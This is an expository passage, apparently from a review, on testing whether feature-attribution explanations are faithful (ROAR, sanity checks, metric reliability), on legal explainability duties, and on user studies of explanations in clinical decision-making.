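In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent on ordinary photographs to 0.5 percent when they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant colour. A network trained from scratch on such pictures reached 63.5 percent, so most of the drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on pictures like these.

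ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests how well an explanation method ranks inputs by importance. Researchers rank the inputs in every training and test case, delete a fixed share from each, starting with the top-ranked, and train a new model on what is left. They repeat this for several shares and compare the new models' accuracy with that of models retrained after random deletion. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random deletion.

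Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative. They deliberately ranked the useless inputs first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless inputs (75 percent) were gone. On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random deletion.

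ROAR requires many training runs because results vary from one run to the next. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method at each level of deletion. At that rate, testing one method against a random comparison at five levels takes 50 training runs. That is under an hour if the model trains in a minute, but it can be impractical for a large image network. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, or 120 runs, and left out the large ImageNet photograph collection because of the computation required. Some applied researchers do run the test. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of brain signals in people with and without autism, used ROAR with random baselines.

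The retrained model may also rely on different inputs from the original. If the original relied on the upper blood pressure reading, the new one can switch to the lower reading and lose little accuracy, even though the chart was right about the original. ROAR therefore shows whether the top-ranked inputs contain information that the others lack, which is closer to a test of the data than of the published model.

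On images, ROAR is also biased toward blurred heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before running the test. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result of a variant, ROAD, in 78 of 81. This is probably because blurred heatmaps cause the test to delete whole patches of the image. On photographs of birds, networks scored 71 percent when retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels, but only 28 percent when the missing pixels formed a random rectangle of the same area.

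This casts some doubt on the methods that did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. The two types that clearly beat random deletion, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. These two may have found what the networks used, or they may have benefited from the shape of what they deleted. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random deletion in this experiment, although it found the right region in nearly every brain scan in Siegel and colleagues' experiment.

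### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and redrew the heatmap after each step. In the second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

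Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, had helped online workers name the highlighted object in Selvaraju and colleagues' study, but that result did not show that the method's maps depended on what the network had learned.

Looking at the maps was not enough to judge the result. The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although its pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original.

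The weight test takes little compute, since it needs no training and only a few dozen heatmaps for each randomised copy. The label test requires training at least one new model. The hospital team's decision trees have no weights of this kind, so the natural equivalent is to shuffle the diagnoses and retrain.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. A method scores higher the more its maps change when the weights are randomized, so a program that printed fresh random noise each time would score almost perfectly. A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map will leave it blank before and after. Guided Backprop did badly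 on the weight test but clearly beat three gradient-based methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the picture and measured the effect.

The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), networks had to classify one of two objects in a picture, and Guided Backprop passed a modified version of the test.

The weight test is too easy to be informative for SHAP and LIME. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that work by removing inputs, as both do, reliably pass it, so a pass only rules out a fault they were unlikely to have.

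### Repeating the explanation and retraining the model

In the simpler of the two kinds of stability test, the team reruns the explanation tool on the same model and patient with a new random seed. If the top five inputs change, the tool has drawn too few samples, and the team can draw more until the list stops changing. Some versions of SHAP for decision trees don't use sampling, so they will pass automatically.

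In the other kind of test, the team retrains the model, say 20 times with different seeds or different samples of patients, and compares the charts. Smoking might appear among the top three inputs in 19 models and cholesterol in only 8. The team could then say that models of this kind usually rely on smoking, but it should describe reliance on cholesterol as a property of its particular model.

The charts may also differ because the retrained models rely on different inputs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes ways to investigate this using a "Rashomon set", a group of different models that predict about equally well. For example, if the charts for two models rank the same input first, altering that input should push both predictions in the same direction. If it doesn't, the models behave differently despite their similar charts.

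A related test changes a patient's data slightly and measures how much the explanation chart changes. A poor score can come from the model, because if the predicted risk jumps after a tiny change in the data, an accurate chart should change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) warns that such scores may not distinguish a weak explanation method from a poorly trained network.

Stability tests on images can take a lot of computing. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tested faithfulness on 1,000 images but ran its robustness and randomisation measures on only 100.

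### Comparing with an interpretable model

The team can also train a small interpretable model, such as a short scoring rule, on the same patients. If it predicts about as well as the black box, the team can publish it instead and avoid having to test explanations. The comparison takes little computing on a table of 20 inputs, but the team has to choose and tune the simple model carefully. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer interpretable models when feasible, but they note that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including language models.

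If the black box predicts much better than the simple model, its charts need not match the simple model's coefficients, because the extra accuracy must come from something the simple model doesn't do. The simple model is then more useful for testing the explanation tool. The team can run the tool on it with the same settings and check whether the chart highlights the inputs that the simple model visibly uses. If it doesn't, a setting is wrong or the team has misunderstood the tool. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the tool works on the black box, where interactions between inputs make predictions harder to explain.

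### How reliable the measures are

A measure of faithfulness should at least give consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with statistics that psychologists use for personality and ability tests. They applied deletion measures to four heatmap methods and a simple edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, and checked whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order across photographs. On their scale, 1 means the same order every time and 0 means a random order. The best result was 0.48, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

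The measures also disagreed with one another. For SHAP, the correlation was 0.00 between a measure that deletes pixels cumulatively, starting with the most relevant, and one that deletes each pixel on its own. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the least relevant pixels first, the edge detector was among the best methods, though its output does not depend on the network. They used a single network and claim only to have proved that such measures can be unreliable.

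The result of a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the deleted input. For example, a model might add twice its first input to its second, with inputs of 1 and 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second looks more important. But adding the same small amount to either input changes the output twice as much for the first, so the first looks more important. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. Replacing inputs with zero makes integrated gradients and three other methods optimal, while adding random noise makes plain gradients and SmoothGrad optimal.

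Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed pixels. The reverse test, which starts with an empty picture and adds the top-ranked pixels, gave steadier rankings, but 80 percent of the methods' scores on it came from pictures very unlike real photographs. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the picture realistic.

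Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for testing measures of explanation quality. A measure's scores should stay about the same when the tool adds noise too weak to change the network's prediction, and get worse when it adds enough noise to change the prediction. On ImageNet photographs, ten popular measures received MetaQuantus scores between 0.48 and 0.70, where a perfect measure would receive 1.

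The highest and lowest scores both went to measures of faithfulness. Pixel-Flipping, a deletion test, scored highest at 0.70, and Faithfulness Correlation, which compares attributions with changes in output, scored lowest at 0.48. After weak noise was added, only about a third of the explanation methods kept their place in the Faithfulness Correlation ranking, which is no better than a random order would do with the three methods tested.

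Measures that compare a heatmap with an outlined object had a different weakness. Their scores often did not get worse after strong noise was added, which matters for medical imaging. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the cause is large outlines, which also distort hit rates on chest X-rays. All their experiments used images, and they stress that a consistent measure may still measure the wrong thing.

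Researchers can also build explanations to maximise a test score, but a good score on that test is then not independent evidence for the explanation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* builds them to maximise scores on deletion and its reverse. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the score on the reverse test directly, then examines the network's hidden calculations because the score reflects only how the output responds to one sequence of changes.

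### What an imperfect test can still show

Hedström and colleagues advise against skipping these tests, even though faithfulness measures did poorly in their study, because these measures, unlike simpler ones, connect the explanation to the model. They recommend using several kinds of measure together.

Most of the evidence against the measures also concerns a harder task than an application paper requires. Tomsett, Picard and their colleagues studied whether a measure can rank several explanation methods, whereas the hospital team only needs to know whether its chart does better than a random ranking. A measure may be reliable enough for that comparison even if it is too noisy to rank SHAP against LIME.

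A clear failure is more informative than a pass, particularly if it persists when the team changes the replacement value. A pass may reflect the choice of replacement value, a blurred map or an easy test. Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should depend on what the model learned, so a heatmap that stays the same when every layer is randomized has a serious problem. A failure still needs investigation, because a correct chart can fail a deletion test when the model uses a duplicate of the deleted input. The team can check for this by deleting correlated inputs together.

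### What checklists and laws ask for

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a reporting checklist for papers that use feature attributions. The checklist recommends testing a method with several measures and reporting where the measures disagree. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that anyone who presents an explanation as reflecting a model must be able to verify that it does. Authors are not required to follow these researchers' recommendations.

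In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the regulation and the purposes of the underlying legislation require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons using a version of Shapley values, and found that the legal setting justified some of the bank's choices but left others open. A lender can therefore be required to give faithful reasons without an agreed way to measure their faithfulness.

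The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems on the market or in use in the EU, so it would affect the hospital team mainly if its model went into use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three duties for high-risk systems. Providers must document how the system works and give its users instructions that include guidance on interpreting the output. For certain listed uses, such as credit scoring, organisations that base decisions on the system must also give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

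Sovrano and colleagues interpret all three duties as requiring explanations to be faithful and stable. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and combined the ratings into a score for each duty. SHAP scored highest for all three duties. For explanations to affected people, it scored 0.80 out of 1, ahead of 0.68 for Anchors, which produces short if-then rules.

These scores cannot replace a test. Sovrano and colleagues based the ratings on published literature, revising initial estimates from ChatGPT, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking held when they varied the weight of each legal requirement, but they kept the ratings fixed in that check. SHAP received 5 out of 5 both for including only inputs that influence the output and for missing none of them, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs that SHAP can give a value of zero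 to an input that decides the output. If both ratings were 3, SHAP's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, just below Anchors. Anchors came second despite the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory.

### The least testing for three common claims

A paper that says its chart shows what the model used needs a deletion test on all the held-back cases, with random deletion for comparison and at least two ways of replacing the deleted values. If the tool draws random samples, the paper should also show that a second run gives nearly the same chart. For heatmaps, it should add the weight test and include an edge detector in the comparison. Passing these tests supports the modest claim that the top-ranked inputs affected the output more than random ones did. If a decision about patients depends on the chart, it would also be reasonable to ask for a planted-feature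 experiment on similar data.

Authors who claim that an explanation **looks right to experts** need experts who did not help build the model, a random sample of cases and a rule for agreement fixed in advance. They should also mix in decoys, such as charts from a model trained on shuffled diagnoses, without telling the experts which are which. If the experts approve the decoys as often as the real charts, their approval is very weak evidence. Even a clear preference for the real charts supports only the claim that the explanations are plausible.

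No computed measure can establish that an explanation helps users. To test that, researchers have to ask the intended users to do the task, or something close to it, and compare their answers with the correct ones. One group should see the prediction and the explanation, and the other should see the prediction alone. If the second group sees no prediction, researchers cannot separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction.

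## What studies with users add

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still lead its user to a bad decision. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), heart specialists looked at counterfactual explanations for a patient whose heart failure might suddenly worsen. One cardiologist worried that a scenario in which higher haemoglobin went with a lower predicted risk might prompt someone to give a transfusion, "which wouldn't be the right step".

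Users can also misread an explanation or learn little from it. Six of the 15 participants at first mistook three separate counterfactual scenarios for successive measurements of one patient. Ten thought that a two-part rule produced by Anchors was too simple or added little to what they already knew. A deletion test would not have detected either problem.

### Liking an explanation and deciding better

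Haas and her co-authors interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist, who compared SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors for a single prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and many praised its bar chart as quick to read. Ten said the chart matched their clinical judgement, which again shows only that it was plausible. Nine commented favourably on the chart as a guide to the prediction's accuracy, although SHAP divides a prediction among the input features in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. The participants made no decisions that could be scored, so the interviews show which display they preferred but not whether it would help them.

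How much people say they rely on a system predicts their behaviour only moderately well. In an experiment with language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on the AI and how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed advice. It accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in how often they used the explanation.

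*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out that following advice is different from deciding well. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two doctors each follow it 80 times. One rejects the 20 wrong answers and gets every case right. The other rejects 20 right answers, accepts all the wrong ones and gets only 60 cases right. A study that measured only agreement with the model would find no difference between them, so researchers have to count over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) separately.

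### What reviewers of user studies found

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched for health-care studies in May 2024. Of the 82 they reviewed, 17 used SHAP and 7 used Grad-CAM. Fifty-five used a single explanation method, 23 combined several in one system, and only four compared methods with one another. The reviewers list 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task, two that measured reliance, and one that measured faithfulness, or whether the explanation correctly reflected the model's reasoning. A health-care study with users is therefore very unlikely to test faithfulness as well.

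*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used feature attributions, mostly heatmaps. For each outcome, the table covers the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
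| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 91% |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

The findings in the first, second and fourth rows come largely from the clinicians' own ratings, which can be too generous. In one of the studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

The 68 percent for decisions combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the explanation. In one study counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the heatmap added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Of the changes they made because of a heatmap, 31 percent were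 for the worse.

### The prediction's effect and the explanation's

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated the two effects in a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 papers. In each experiment, people sorted cases into classes, with different participants in each group. Haag expressed the results as standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

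People who saw a prediction with an explanation did better than people without help by 0.52 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who saw only the prediction by just 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.09 means that the average participant with explanations would outperform about 54 percent of those who saw only the prediction.

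Even the average difference of 0.09 may be an overestimate, because the difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant in experiments with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The average also covers real variation between tasks, so some explanations may help a good deal and others may do harm.

Experiments with doctors fit this picture. The table gives their average diagnostic accuracy.

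| Participants | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant change |
| 76 dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, 2025 | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that AI predictions improved the accuracy of 109 clinicians, but that adding explanations gave no significant further gain in a comparison of 116. The explanations did increase trust and confidence, so a questionnaire alone would have made them look more helpful than they were.

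In the 2025 study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, a statistically significant gain with an effect size of 0.29 standard deviations. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same people worked both with and without explanations, a design that Haag excluded because experience in one condition can carry over to the next.

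*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger benefit. Manufacturing experts who saw heatmaps had a median error rate one fifth that of experts who saw only the model's predictions. This ratio does not show how many mistakes the heatmaps prevented, since it would be the same for a fall from 50 to 10 percent as for one from 5 to 1 percent. A heatmap may be especially useful when it directs someone to a spot they can judge for themselves.

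Results from working hospitals are scarce and conflicting. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Another study, across three centres, found a significant improvement. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time, and there is hardly any evidence on patient outcomes.

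Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. A doctor who does better with an explained prediction may therefore still do worse than the model alone.

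### When the model is wrong

People often want explanations to help doctors overrule a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone saw three predictions from an ordinary model and three from a model deliberately given a systematic bias, and a random half also saw explanations.

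| Model | Change in accuracy with prediction only | Change with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are from a baseline of 73.0 percent without AI. With the biased model, explanations reduced the drop by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations might have prevented more than half of the drop, though not all of it, or made it slightly worse.

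Other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to protect users from wrong AI advice. Ud Din and colleagues cite one with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. People had designed those heatmaps by hand, so an unfaithful explanation tool can't have caused the failure. In another study, ten clinicians accepted 86 percent of predictions even when the researchers had deliberately chosen misclassified cases. In a further experiment, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

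More detailed explanations can reduce users' understanding and accuracy. In a study of 28 clinicians assessing possible breast cancer, both fell as the explanations became more elaborate. Haas and colleagues mention an experiment in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall but overruled the model's mistakes less often. Average accuracy can therefore improve while users become less vigilant, which would matter more if the model became less accurate after the study.

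In two studies, explanations reduced over-reliance. One showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues think such explanations work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of glancing at a highlighted area. But the studies had only 10 and 16 participants, too few to be conclusive.

### Small samples, stand-ins and weak comparisons

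The median imaging study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had ten participants. A simple experiment would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as Haag's 0.09. Testing the same people under both conditions reduces that number, but ten clinicians would still be far too few. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help. If journals prefer positive results, the small studies they publish will also tend to exaggerate the benefit, although Haag tested for this and found no sign of it.

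Students and other lay people are easier to recruit than specialists, but they may use explanations differently. In one study that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, the most experienced participants gained the most when explanations accompanied the prediction, while the least experienced declined the most. Testing only students could have led to the wrong conclusion about specialists. The reviewers excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, but the remaining studies still include medical students. The largest study in the imaging review had 118 non-expert participants.

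That study also made a weak comparison. Its participants saw counterfactuals, LIME or LRP, and rated counterfactuals best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. No group saw only predictions, so the ratings can't show whether any of the three was better than no explanation. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless treat the study as the strongest evidence for explanations based on examples. Haag compared task performance with explanations to performance with predictions alone and found differences of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

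Comparing real explanations with sham ones is a tougher test. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes sham explanations for a system that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. If clinicians do as well with a sham explanation as with a real one, the benefit must come from something other than the explanation's content, such as reassurance or a reason to look at the case again.

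### What users can reveal and what only the model can

Studies with users test the prediction, chart, screen layout, person and task together. They can therefore detect misreading, time pressure and over-reliance, which are not properties of the chart. They can also detect benefits that have little to do with any one prediction. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who received an explanation of an AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability. They then delegated more tasks to the AI and made better choices about which ones to delegate.

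But if an explanation doesn't help, a user study alone may not show why. The neurosurgeons' heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which had found the right region in nearly every brain scan in Siegel and colleagues' known-answer experiment. The heatmaps may have been faithful but marked only what a neurosurgeon could already see. Or SmoothGrad may have worked less well on this model and task. Only a test on the model itself could distinguish these possibilities, which call for different remedies.

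A calculation can also estimate how much explanations could have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether reviews were positive. It estimated that people who made full use of the information in the texts could have been roughly 10 and 15 percent more accurate, respectively, than people with only the AI's prediction. All three types of explanation tested improved the detection of deception, but most of the potential gain remained unused. A low estimate would have shown the researchers that even a perfect explanation could add little.

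A good result with users doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a false explanation can prompt a doctor to look again and catch a mistake. Even if the chart helped cardiologists, the invented hospital team would still have to test the model to show that it relied on smoking.
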